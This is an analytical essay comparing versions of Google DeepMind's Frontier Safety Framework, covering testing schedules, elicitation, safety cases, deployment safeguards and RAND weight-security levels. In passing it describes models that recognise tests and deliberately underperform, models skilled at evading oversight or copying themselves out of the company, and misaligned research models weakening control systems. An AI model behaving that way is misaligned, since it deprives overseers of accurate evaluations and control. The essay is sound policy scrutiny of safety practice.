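In version 3.0, Google DeepMind tied its risk assessment to the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It would also assess later versions if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", until it retired the model or released a more capable one. This closed the largest gap in version 1.0, which allowed Google to release a model months after its last test. The wording also became firmer. In 2024 Google "aimed" to test its models and in February 2025 it "intended" to, but version 3.0 states that it does.

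Google was already testing models before release. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had undergone "pre-release testing", although Google had not yet published a report on it. The new rule partly formalized an existing practice but still made it harder to abandon.

Version 3.1 requires the assessment "prior to" the first external deployment, where version 3.0 used only "for". It also names a critical capability assessment, which is the full check against the thresholds, and a material capability change assessment, which is a lighter check of whether an updated model needs the full one. Google DeepMind does the lighter check after a post-training run, based on the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may add cut-down versions of the early warning evaluations, and may also screen models not at the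 frontier.

A particularly good feature of the screening step is that it compares each update with the last version that had a full assessment. Comparing each update only with its immediate predecessor could miss small gains that add up. Suppose Google updates Heron five times and each update raises its score by 10%. The total increase is 61%, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

However, version 3.1 loosened the requirement for a full reassessment. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough to require one, and Google explained that such an increase might undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. Version 3.1 makes that explanation a second condition, so Google must also believe that the increase could undermine those reasons. The change is defensible, since a model that gets much better at translation hardly needs new biology tests. But Google now has to judge how dangerous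 an improvement is before deciding whether to run the tests that would best measure the danger.

Google treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version with far more post-training than the original therefore counts as an update and gets the lighter check first, even if users would think of it as a new model.

Google need not assess the exact version it releases, either. For Gemini 3 Pro, it ran its full set of CBRN tests on "a similar earlier version". It then screened the final version, found no material change and did limited extra testing as a precaution. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating weeks of work, provided the screening can detect changes in dangerous capabilities as well as general ones.

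### The low-risk exemption

Version 3.1 lets Google skip the full assessment for a small, "low-risk" release only if its governance function finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable "even if the model has reached a T/CCL" (a TCL or a CCL). Read strictly, this condition is demanding, because Google must assume that the untested model is dangerous and still be satisfied that the release is safe.

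Some exemption was probably necessary, because the outside specialists Google asks to test a model for danger also seem to count as external users. They could not contribute to the full assessment if they got access only after it was finished.

The exemption covers far more than safety testers, though. Google gives "a small number of trusted testers" as an example but sets no maximum number of recipients, no time limit and no restriction on what they may do with the model. The condition is also odd, because Google must have a safety case if the model has reached a CCL, but the assessment it is skipping is the main way to find out whether it has.

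On 30 September 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). General access followed on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). If the September release counted as low-risk, version 3.1 allowed Google to leave the full assessment until the two weeks between the two releases, an exemption that version 3.0 did not include.

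### Moving the alert threshold

Since version 2.0, Google has been free to test more often or adjust an alert threshold if fast progress makes the buffer inadequate. The natural adjustment would be to lower the threshold so that the alert comes sooner.

Version 3.1 keeps this option and adds another, "updating the alert threshold" after a model has passed it, if Google finds the risk acceptable and the model still "distant" from the CCL. Google doesn't specify the direction, but it presumably means raising the threshold, since lowering one that the model has already passed would achieve little. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google could instead respond to a model "quite distant" from a CCL by adding further assessments that would show when stronger safeguards were necessary.

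Raising an alert threshold can be right, because if Google set it too low, every later model will pass it and the alert will no longer be useful. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, passed the cyber alert threshold but could not complete any of the simulated attacks in a harder set. A higher threshold based on that set might be more informative.

But an alert also affects how later models are tested. Google did additional cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, according to a passage from the 3.1 Pro model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to technology companies' documents. If Google had raised the threshold after Gemini 3 Pro, it might not have had this reason to look more closely at Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be more capable. Google also decides what counts as "distant", and version 3.1 of the framework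 doesn't require it to announce that it has moved a threshold.

The change log describes all the changes to this process as "more detail on our risk management process". Rijo classes that item as editorial, which is too generous because it includes the extra condition for reassessing updates, the low-risk exemption and the movable threshold, each of which gives Google a way to do less.

### Fixed dates, releases and internal use

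The table follows Heron through the schedule above, with a few events added. It has no column for version 2.0, because that version's term "regularly" does not specify when a test is due.

| Point in Heron's life | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 of the main training run | Test due | No fixed test | No fixed test |
| One month into fine-tuning: Google's staff start using Heron | No test due | No fixed test | No fixed test |
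| Three months into fine-tuning | Test due | No fixed test | No fixed test |
| Four months: 30 trusted outsiders get access | No test due | Full assessment | Google may skip the full assessment |
| Five months: public release | No test due | New assessment if Heron has materially improved | Full assessment, if Google skipped it earlier |
| Seven months: updated version | Test fell due at six months | Full assessment if the update is materially better | Full assessment if, in addition, the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk |

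Testing at fixed intervals can reveal a dangerous ability while the model is still in training, and Google cannot postpone the test by postponing the release. The weakness of this approach is that capabilities grow unevenly. A new way of connecting a model to tools might make it much more dangerous without any increase in effective compute, while another model might gain no important capabilities in three months.

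Testing a model at release focuses effort where it does most to prevent misuse, because outsiders cannot misuse the model before then unless they steal it. But a model is worth stealing before release too. Google requires security mitigations for a model that has reached a CCL, even during development, which means someone must first discover that it has reached one.

The rules for internal use have the same problem. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a research CCL or the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL needs approval before high-risk internal deployment. However, the framework doesn't require a full assessment before that deployment, so Heron could help build Google's security systems for four months before anyone had to check whether the rule applied. Google DeepMind does manage risk throughout development, but only "as appropriate".

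This may not matter much for the research CCLs, because Google would probably notice a large acceleration in its own progress. It matters more for stealth, because everyday use is a poor way to discover that a model is good at avoiding oversight.

A framework text on METR's website (2025) suggests a better standard: specific trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations "throughout development and deployment". Version 3.1 schedules lighter checks after post-training and the full assessment before external release, but has no trigger point before internal use. Between 2024 and 2026, Google's schedule became stronger for public releases but weaker for models still inside the company. Google could have avoided this weakening by keeping the testing intervals when it added the release test.

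### Drawing out a model's full ability

A well-timed test can still miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't try hard enough to bring it out. This effort is called elicitation. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, lists proper elicitation, consistent testing and suitable baselines among the things that make an assessment valid.

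In version 1.0, Google DeepMind defined a model's capabilities to include those resulting from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through long tasks. Google DeepMind listed state-of-the-art elicitation as future work, to avoid underestimating its models' capabilities.

Version 2.0 moved elicitation into the description of the tests. Google would "seek to equip" a model with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", to make the tests more likely to cover systems people would probably build with it. This gave testers a clearer instruction but covered less, because a system can be foreseeable without being likely. It also no longer mentioned fine-tuning, which is one of the first things someone who stole the model's weights might try. Version 3.0 kept almost the same wording.

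Version 3.1 added inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. This matters a great deal, because a tester can spend it on longer reasoning or on more attempts. In the cyber tests for Gemini 3 Pro, Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success is

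1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% with 10 attempts, and 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98% with 200

The same model will probably fail the challenge in one set-up and almost certainly solve it in the other. Google is therefore right to name inference compute, but it only "seeks to apply" an "appropriate" amount, and the framework doesn't explain how to choose that amount.

More attempts may not help if the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. The CBRN part of Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". The testing rules in version 3.1, published six months earlier, don't mention the problem, so Google can still choose whether to check for it.

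## Safeguards at deployment: from fixed tiers to case-by-case judgment

When tests show that a model has reached a CCL, Google has to decide which safeguards the model needs before release. In version 1.0, Google planned to choose from four fixed levels of safeguards. Since version 2.0, its staff have instead designed safeguards for each case and argued in writing that they are good enough.

### The four deployment levels

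Google DeepMind numbered the levels in version 1.0 from 0 to 3.

| Level | What Google would do |
|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Train the model for safety and filter general misuse |
| 1: Mitigations targeting the critical capability | Apply the usual industry safeguards against the specific ability, where appropriate, and have a red team attack them periodically |
| 2: Safety case with red-team validation | Set a target for robustness, aimed at keeping incidents below a number fixed beforehand, and release the model only after showing that the safeguards meet it |
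| 3: Prevention of access | Make it very unlikely that anyone can reach the ability at all, and tightly restrict and monitor internal use |

Level 1 mostly concerns what Google does, while level 2 concerns how well it works. Suppose Google had put Heron, the imaginary model, at level 2 and decided to accept one incident a year, meaning one person who gets usable help with a biological weapon. Suppose also that 200 people a year try, that each makes 50 attempts, and that every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of getting past the safeguards. The expected number of incidents is

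200 × (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰)

This equals 1 when *p* is about 0.0001, or one attempt in 10,000. If a red team makes *n* attempts and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*, so it would need about 30,000 failed attempts to show that Heron meets the target. Software can make many of these attempts, and anyone with the target and the results could see whether Heron had passed.

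The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. If 2,000 people try instead of 200, the same safeguards allow ten incidents a year. Attackers also share what works, so a single published jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) can raise every attacker's chance of success.

Level 3 was stricter still. Google called the technical means of reaching it "an open research problem", so on a literal reading the company could not have released a model that needed level 3 until somebody solved it.

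However, Google called the measures illustrative and never assigned a deployment level to any CCL, leaving that for future work. It also gave no figure for the acceptable number of incidents. Version 1.0 required only "appropriate" deployment mitigations, and Google could have decided that level 1 was appropriate for every CCL. The February 2025 revision therefore removed an unfinished plan for a measurable limit.

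### The procedure that replaced them

Under version 2.0, Google's staff develop safeguards aimed at the dangerous ability and assess how robust they would be in a safety case, which covers factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. After release, Google updates the safety case through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models, and may also change the safeguards.

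Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where a company typically writes the argument and a regulator examines it. Under Google's procedure, the company does both. Even so, a written argument has advantages over a list of safeguards. Heron's safety case might rest on three premises: filters block nearly all dangerous requests, monitoring catches people who keep trying, and whatever gets through is too little to build a weapon. A reviewer who doubts one premise can ask for the evidence behind it and work out how much of the argument still holds without that premise.

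Google DeepMind explained the change in a footnote. It had derived the new procedure from level 2, which it now considered worth applying to all CCLs, and it believed the procedure "extends naturally" to risks that would have required level 3.

Under version 1.0, Google could have released a model at a CCL without a safety case by choosing level 1. Version 2.0 clearly strengthened the framework by making a safety case part of the process for every misuse CCL, including those for AI research.

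The point about level 3 is only partly right. A safety case can argue that almost nobody will have access to an ability, so one procedure can handle both levels. But level 3 would have let Google decide in advance that some abilities must stay out of reach. For example, Google might have assigned level 3 to its 2024 threshold for experts developing novel biological threats. Under the new procedure, the people reviewing a particular release decide how much access is tolerable after the model is finished, when the company presumably wants to launch it.

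The footnote doesn't explain why Google kept level 2's safety case but not its target. At level 2, Google would have set the target and then tested the safeguards against it. In version 2.0, staff develop the safeguards and the safety case together by "iterating", and the framework doesn't require them to settle on an acceptable level of risk first. Medical researchers name the main outcome of a drug trial before it starts, because a company that chooses it afterwards can nearly always find one on which the drug did well. Google's staff could run into the same problem without being dishonest, since it is easy to regard a result as good enough after months of working towards it.

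Version 1.0 called for a red team to validate the safeguards before release at level 2. The misuse procedure in version 2.0 mentions red-teaming only after release and calls the tests before release "assurance evaluations", which may well have included red-teaming but didn't have to. Version 3.0 again lists red-teaming as an example of testing before release, but it loosened the duties after release. In version 2.0 the safety case "will be updated", while in version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary" on the basis of monitoring. Version 3.1 names incidents as one source of information for such updates, but keeps "may".

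When it announced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) presented the new approach to safeguards as more consistent. The procedure is more consistent, because it is now the same for every misuse CCL. But the safeguards themselves can vary more than under fixed levels, because reviewers may judge two equally dangerous models differently.

### Which releases need a review

Version 2.0 required the review only before "general availability", which Google defined as public deployment intended for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. If Google had offered Heron to the whole public as an experimental preview, not meant for production, it could have argued that no review was required. The "experimental" label would have done little to deter the people most likely to misuse Heron. Google would still have had to develop safeguards and a safety case, but nobody would have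 had to approve the safety case before the preview began.

Version 3.0 extended the review to all external deployments, one of the clearest improvements in any of the revisions. Reviewers may consider a release's scale, so a small private release can still go ahead with lighter safeguards, but someone has to make that judgment. The low-risk exemption in version 3.1 lets Google skip the capability assessment, but not the risk approval, for some small releases.

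In version 3.0, Google also extended the review to internal use, but only for models at the AI-research CCLs, because such a model can do harm without leaving the company. Google's staff might give it more and more of their research, and if it were misaligned, it could weaken the systems meant to control it or the models it helped to build. The misuse CCLs don't raise the same concern, because outsiders can misuse a model, such as for a chemical attack, only if they get access to it.

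Version 3.0 applied this rule to "large scale" internal deployments, and version 3.1 applies it to "high-risk" ones instead. Google DeepMind defines these as uses that could enable severe threat scenarios. Imagine that Heron has reached a research CCL and that Google uses it in two ways:

- Thousands of office staff use it to summarise their email.
- Ten engineers use it to write the access controls for the servers that hold Google's model weights.

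The rule in version 3.0 would probably cover the email and miss the access controls. The rule in version 3.1 does the opposite, which makes much more sense, but risk is harder to check than scale. An auditor could count Heron's users, whereas Google has to judge which uses are high-risk. A long list of individually harmless tasks might never qualify, even if together they gave the model a great deal of influence. Google could have avoided this trade-off by keeping both conditions and requiring a review when either was met.

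Some internal safeguards predate version 3.0. In version 1.0, level 2 included some protection against inappropriate internal access, such as automatic monitoring and logging of large internal deployments, and level 3 went further. These protections could have applied to a model with dangerous biological knowledge. Version 2.0 left them out of the misuse procedure, although it proposed monitoring models that might deceive their overseers. In version 3.1, Google says that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions deal effectively with insider misuse, and that its misuse thresholds require nothing more at this stage. Google may be right, since few employees are likely to want a biological weapon. But one who does may be able to use a version of the model with weaker safeguards than the public gets, and the framework contains no evidence about how often the baseline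 controls would catch that person.

### What the safety case may take into account

Version 3.0 lists five kinds of evidence that a misuse safety case "could" consider:

- how far the safeguards reduce the risk, for example how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists jailbreaks
- how likely and how harmful misuse would be, whether the model's capabilities might improve after the assessment, and what would happen if somebody got round or switched off the safeguards
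- the scale of the deployment
- the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models
- the frequency and severity of past incidents

The list for the research CCLs leaves out other companies' models and adds the model's own propensities, such as any tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

All five are relevant, and the second is particularly useful because it makes staff think about how the safeguards might fail after release. But Google doesn't specify how much weight each should get, or set a minimum standard that safeguards must meet regardless of the other evidence. A safety case could therefore conclude that the risk is acceptable despite mediocre safeguards, because the deployment is small and there have been few past incidents.

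The absence of past attacks should count least when the potential harm is greatest. Google says safeguards may not need to be as strong if data suggest that people rarely attempt to misuse models at the CCL. The first model to reach a CCL has no such data, except perhaps from other companies. Even later, the data will be of little use for estimating the rate of rare events. If attacks occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is *e*^(−3λ), which is still about 5% when λ is 1. Three years without an attack therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a rate of nearly one a year. That isn't very reassuring if a single attack could kill thousands. The history of smaller incidents, such as failed attempts, is more informative.

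Much of the rest depends on estimates. Google DeepMind acknowledges in version 3.0 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and that it relies on expert estimates for whatever testing can't measure. That candour is welcome. Google also leans towards caution when it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. But once a model has reached one, the framework doesn't specify whether uncertainty about the quality of its safeguards should make the reviewers more cautious.

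### Residual risk and the smaller role of the safety case

Version 3.1 requires a residual risk assessment for every model that reaches a TCL or CCL, but requires a safety case only at a CCL. At the CBRN TCL, Google therefore has to develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and get approval before external release. Version 3.0 required none of this below the CCL, though Google said it applied safeguards before a CCL "where appropriate".

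A residual risk assessment is an estimate of how much risk is left, which may be too much. A safety case is an argument that the risk is acceptable. People who have to argue for release may overlook evidence against it, so a separate assessment is a sensible check.

The safety case has become somewhat less central, however. In version 3.0, the assessment of safeguards "takes the form of" a safety case, and the governance function must find the case for each CCL adequate. In version 3.1, the safety case supplements the assessment, and the governance function must find the residual risk acceptable, "including a safety case" at a CCL. That phrase could mean either that the safety case must still be adequate on its own or that the reviewers need only consider one when they judge the risk as a whole. Under the second reading, they could approve Heron despite a gap in its safety case because they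 judged the overall risk acceptable. Google probably didn't intend this and could rule it out by adding a sentence.

The definition of a safety case has also changed. In version 2.0, a safety case showed how Google had "minimised" severe risks to an appropriate level. Since version 3.0, it has only had to show that Google has "reduced" them to an appropriate level. The practical difference is small, because "to an appropriate level" already qualified "minimised". But a reviewer using version 2.0 could have asked whether a cheap extra safeguard would lower the risk further. Under the later wording, that question is irrelevant once the risk is low enough.

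Version 3.1 also adds a more important passage, in which Google explains that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit future models, so the specific measures "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached". Versions 1.0 and 2.0 listed preparing mitigation plans "in advance" as a core component of a framework, while versions 3.0 and 3.1 call for "proactive" plans. The new passage makes explicit what the procedure had implied since February 2025, which is that Google commits in advance only to a way of choosing safeguards.

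### Heron at the CBRN threshold

Suppose Heron has reached the threshold for biological or CBRN weapons under whichever version is in force, and Google wants to release it publicly. The table shows what Google must produce and who could detect a failure.

| Version | What Google must produce | Who could tell if it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "Appropriate" safeguards. If Google chose level 2, also a safety case, a robustness target and red-team results that meet it | At level 2, anyone inside Google who had the target and the results. At level 1, nobody with certainty |
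| 2.0 | Safeguards, a safety case and a finding that the case is adequate, before general availability | Staff could notice a missing document or approval, but have no fixed standard for judging its quality |
| 3.0 | The same, before any external release | As in 2.0, with fewer disputes about which releases count |
| 3.1 | Safeguards, a residual risk assessment, a safety case and a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable | As in 3.0, with one more document whose absence staff could notice |

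Since version 2.0, it has become easier to tell whether Google has skipped a step, but not whether it has done a step badly. If Google sold Heron without a safety case, it would break its own rules, and an employee with access to the files could prove it, as could an official enforcing California's law who managed to obtain them. But a safety case with weak evidence still meets the requirement if the reviewers accept it, because the framework defines adequate safeguards as those that reduce the increase in the likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level" and doesn't define "acceptable".

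Outsiders are worse off than employees because no version of the deployment procedure requires Google to publish the safety case. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report tests from both before and after they apply safeguards, and found that most report only one or the other. Tests without safeguards show how dangerous the model could be, and tests with them show whether the safeguards work. For Heron, readers would need to see both its raw abilities and its 99% refusal rate to judge how much harm the other 1% could do and how hard those abilities were to reach.

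Google's recent reporting goes further than the framework requires. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes about eight pages on misuse safeguards, separate from the capability assessments. These pages describe tests of how much the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, for both cyberattacks and chemical or biological harm. Outsiders can learn much more from a report like this than from a promise of internal review, but the deployment procedure would allow Google to leave those pages out next time.

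### Flexible safeguards and a fixed target

Google had good reasons not to tie each CCL to a fixed set of safeguards. Version 1.0 noted that some dangerous abilities are closely linked to beneficial ones, and that harmful use can be hard to distinguish from legitimate use. A filter that blocks most questions about viruses would protect against some attacks but make the model far less useful to vaccine researchers. Attack methods also change quickly, so a fixed set chosen in May 2024 might offer little protection two years later.

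The need to adapt safeguards explains why Google dropped the tiers, but not why it dropped the target. Level 2 already let Google choose and replace its safeguards, and set a different target for each ability and type of release. It required only that Google set the target before the test.

A better objection is that incidents are hard to count. Someone who gets help with a weapon won't report it, and a company that monitors poorly will record fewer incidents, so a low count could reflect either strong safeguards or poor monitoring. It also isn't clear what would count as a single incident of manipulation. For an attack that could kill thousands, the only acceptable number is close to zero, and no one can verify that by waiting to see what happens.

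These are strong reasons not to rely on a count after release, but weaker reasons to have no target at all, because Google could set one that it can test beforehand. It might require that a team of specialists fail to find a general jailbreak for biological questions in 1,000 hours of trying. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and passing wouldn't prove that Heron was safe, but Google would find it hard to dismiss a failure.

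Version 2.0 probably strengthened this part of the framework, since a compulsory safety case at every misuse CCL is worth more than a target that Google had not set and might never have applied. Much of the remaining improvement came from version 3.0, which closed the general-availability gap and covered some internal use. Version 3.1 extended the procedure to less severe risks. None of these versions restored the idea of setting the pass mark in advance. Google already tests how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks, so it could record the result it requires before testing begins and publish it with the outcome, while remaining free to choose its safeguards.

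## Security for model weights

Deployment safeguards are no help once somebody has copied a model's weights, and Google has no way of getting the copy back.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights are an attractive target. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words, so a thief avoids almost the whole expense. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND also names Google among the organisations that had suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

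### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. The table shows which attackers each of RAND's five security levels (SLs) should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
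| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million (an insider needs far less) |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

Each level has a goal, which is to stop those attackers, and a benchmark, which lists the measures a system would need, at a minimum, to meet that goal. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for data centres at that level.

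For Google's framework, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The experts' estimates suggest why. The experts gave an SL2-type attacker at most a 20% chance of getting useful help through bribery at an average technology company with basic security, and the most capable SL3-type attacker a 60 to 80% chance.

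### Google's own levels in version 1.0

In May 2024 Google DeepMind listed five security levels of its own, numbered from 0 to 4.

| Level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Multi-factor authentication, basic access controls, secure software development, red-team tests |
| 1: Controlled access | Locked-down storage, separation of development models from production models, unforgeable records of where a model came from |
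| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers reach models only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights at all, even together; chips with confidential computing, which shields data while the chip is processing it; dedicated hardware for valuable models |

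Most of these measures restrict Google's own staff, and many are easy to check. An auditor could ask whether a particular engineer can copy Heron's weights without anyone else's approval.

However, Google left assigning the levels to CCLs for future work, so the text did not rule out level 0 for a model that could help build a biological weapon, as long as Google considered that "appropriate". The closest it came was to include security level 2 among the measures for deployment level 2, but it had not assigned the deployment levels to CCLs either.

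Google also gave approximate RAND equivalents, from L3 for its level 1 to L5 for its level 4. These 2024 labels refer to an interim RAND paper from 2023 and don't line up neatly with the levels in RAND's final report. Google listed confidential computing under L5, for example, while the final report introduces it at SL4. So the SL2 that Google recommended nine months later doesn't by itself show that it had lowered its standards. It is safer to compare the security measures themselves.

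### Version 2.0 assigns a level to each misuse threshold

In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped its own security levels and recommended a RAND level for each misuse CCL, a category that then included the AI-research CCLs. The table shows how the recommendations have changed since.

| Threshold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN CCL (biology only in 1.0) | None | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
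| Cyber CCLs | None | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation CCL | No such threshold | No such threshold | SL2 | SL2+ |
| AI research: acceleration | None | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| AI research: automation | None | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Instrumental reasoning (a TCL in 3.1) | No such threshold | None | None | None |
| CBRN TCL | No such threshold | No such threshold | No such threshold | None |

This was the mapping Google had promised in version 1.0. Readers could now see and dispute which attackers Google thought the defences should stop at each threshold, and its reasons.

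The change left the framework without a list of concrete measures. Google adopted RAND's principles but not its benchmarks, and quoted RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a complete standard and should not overrule a security team's judgment. That is a fair reading of RAND, and a fixed list of measures would age quickly. But RAND also meant the benchmarks to help show when an organisation's security consistently falls short of what experts expect. Without them, "SL2" means that the system would probably stop an opportunistic professional, and an inspector has no agreed list to check that claim against. The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence of security, since most advanced intruders go undetected for years, according to RAND.

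Google's 2024 levels dealt largely with what its own staff could do with the weights, whereas SL2 is not designed to stop a dishonest employee. For the next 14 months, the level Google recommended for its CBRN and cyber thresholds therefore did not cover insider theft, one of the likelier ways to lose a model.

Google's actual security may have been better than this. Google described the levels as minimums for the whole field and said that its own practice "may commonly exceed" them. *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but acknowledged that none of this was public. If that is right, Google's recommendation for misuse probably added little to what the leading companies were already doing.

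Version 2.0 still strengthened this part of the framework, because even a low minimum attached to a threshold constrains Google more than a detailed list of options from which it had chosen none. The revision also made compliance harder to check.

### From SL2 to SL2+

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind kept the same levels, assigned SL2 to the new manipulation threshold, and restored some measures in footnotes. SL2 "may include" physical security, authentication and secure storage. SL3 may add measures to prevent unilateral access and the removal of data, and SL4 may add isolation of the weights and better-protected data centres. These descriptions are much vaguer than the 2024 ones, but they indicate what Google has in mind.

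In version 3.1 Google DeepMind raised the three misuse domains to "Security Level 2+", a level of its own that takes SL2 as a baseline and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Its examples include:

- a dedicated team for insider risk, with background checks and identity verification for staff who have sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
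- a rule that untrusted inputs are processed only in isolated environments
- red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers
- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

The GovAI team member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, lists SL2+ as one of the update's two main improvements and describes it as especially valuable against insiders. It is a real gain because it moves Google's recommendation towards covering insiders and well-resourced criminals, the attackers that RAND places at SL3 and that SL2 does not cover.

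How far it has moved is less clear. At level 2 of version 1.0, an engineer outside Heron's core team who wanted to sell its weights would normally have needed an accomplice. SL2 isn't meant to stop such an engineer. At SL2+, a background check might reveal a motive and the insider-risk team might notice odd behaviour, but none of Google's examples would prevent the engineer from copying the weights without help. Google lists measures against unilateral access only from SL3 upwards. To reduce insider risk, RAND considers it critical to cut the number of people with access and to harden the software they use to reach the weights.

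SL2+ therefore seems to rely more on deterring and catching insiders than on making it impossible for one person to steal the weights. Google's list gives only examples, so Google could restrict access further at this level. But RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" these attackers, while Google says only that the extra measures in SL2+ are "designed to address" the risks they pose.

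Version 3.1 also extends security from theft to unauthorised modification. Someone who can alter Heron's weights could remove its safeguards or plant hidden behaviour without stealing the weights. The extension fills a gap, but RAND's report covers only theft, copying and mimicry, so a RAND level does not measure how well Google protects a model from tampering. Among the examples for SL2+, the review of training data addresses this danger most directly.

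### Why not higher for weapons and cyberattacks?

Google stops short of SL3 at the CBRN threshold because it doubts that the people who would gain most from the model pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's SL3 attackers. Those people have low to medium resources.

This would settle the matter if the thief and the user had to be the same person. But a crime syndicate could steal Heron and sell copies, or an angry employee could post the weights online, and then someone with very few resources could download them. Even if each potential thief is unlikely to succeed, there may be many of them. If ten capable groups each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

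1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In Google's favour, a group that spends $1 million stealing the weights has good reason to keep them to itself, so a public leak is less likely than a theft. This argument applies less to an employee who acts out of anger or conviction.

Version 3.1 keeps this reasoning almost unchanged, which is awkward because SL2+ is meant to deal with insiders and well-resourced groups. The argument for stopping short of SL3 is weak if those attackers matter at the CBRN threshold, and the "+" is unnecessary if they don't. SL2+ could still make sense as a compromise, since the measures it adds probably disrupt research less than strict limits on access would. Google discusses the burden on innovation for cyber and manipulation, but not for CBRN.

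For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but argues that automated defence and society's adaptation after a theft make the burden of higher security unwarranted. This is partly persuasive, because a model that finds security flaws helps defenders fix them, and SL3 wouldn't stop a state intelligence agency anyway. Stopping one would require SL4, where RAND expects much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience.

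However, nobody can adapt to a theft they haven't noticed. Defenders can also use Heron through Google's ordinary service, so a stolen copy mostly benefits attackers, who get it without safeguards. And SL3 would help against crime syndicates, which have an obvious use for a model that assists with hacking. SL2+ partly addresses that last concern, but Google mentions only states in its published reasoning.

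The argument is stronger for manipulation. Google expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, which leaves more time to respond even if the theft is discovered late.

### The AI-research thresholds

The highest RAND security levels Google recommends have always been for AI research. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained that if models that speed up or automate AI development spread uncontrolled, society could find it much harder to keep up with AI progress.

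SL3 nevertheless looks low for the acceleration threshold. A thief needs a lot of computing power to turn faster research into a more powerful model, and states are among the few actors that have it. SL3 should stop industrial spies but not a leading intelligence agency. In version 3.0, Google added the argument that acceleration will come from models built into a laboratory's wider workflows, so the weights alone are worth less. This is plausible, but an intruder skilled enough to take the weights might take some of the surrounding software too.

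For full automation, Google recommends SL4 but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it, because protecting its own model achieves little if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal. This argument is sound for a company in the middle of the field but much weaker for the leader, because a thief has no equivalent model to steal elsewhere.

Google also acknowledged in 2025 that such security would take time to build. RAND advises companies that may need to move up several security levels within a few years to start on the more advanced measures early, alongside the basic ones. The framework calls for SL4 once a model has reached the automation threshold but sets no date for starting the work, so the alert threshold is the only built-in warning.

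Since version 3.0, Google has noted that security also protects against a model that copies itself out of the company. A model that is good at evading oversight is an obvious candidate for this, but Google recommends no security level for the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL and only has to judge that the model's security is "adequate".

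## Wording: the halt clause, recommendations and conditions

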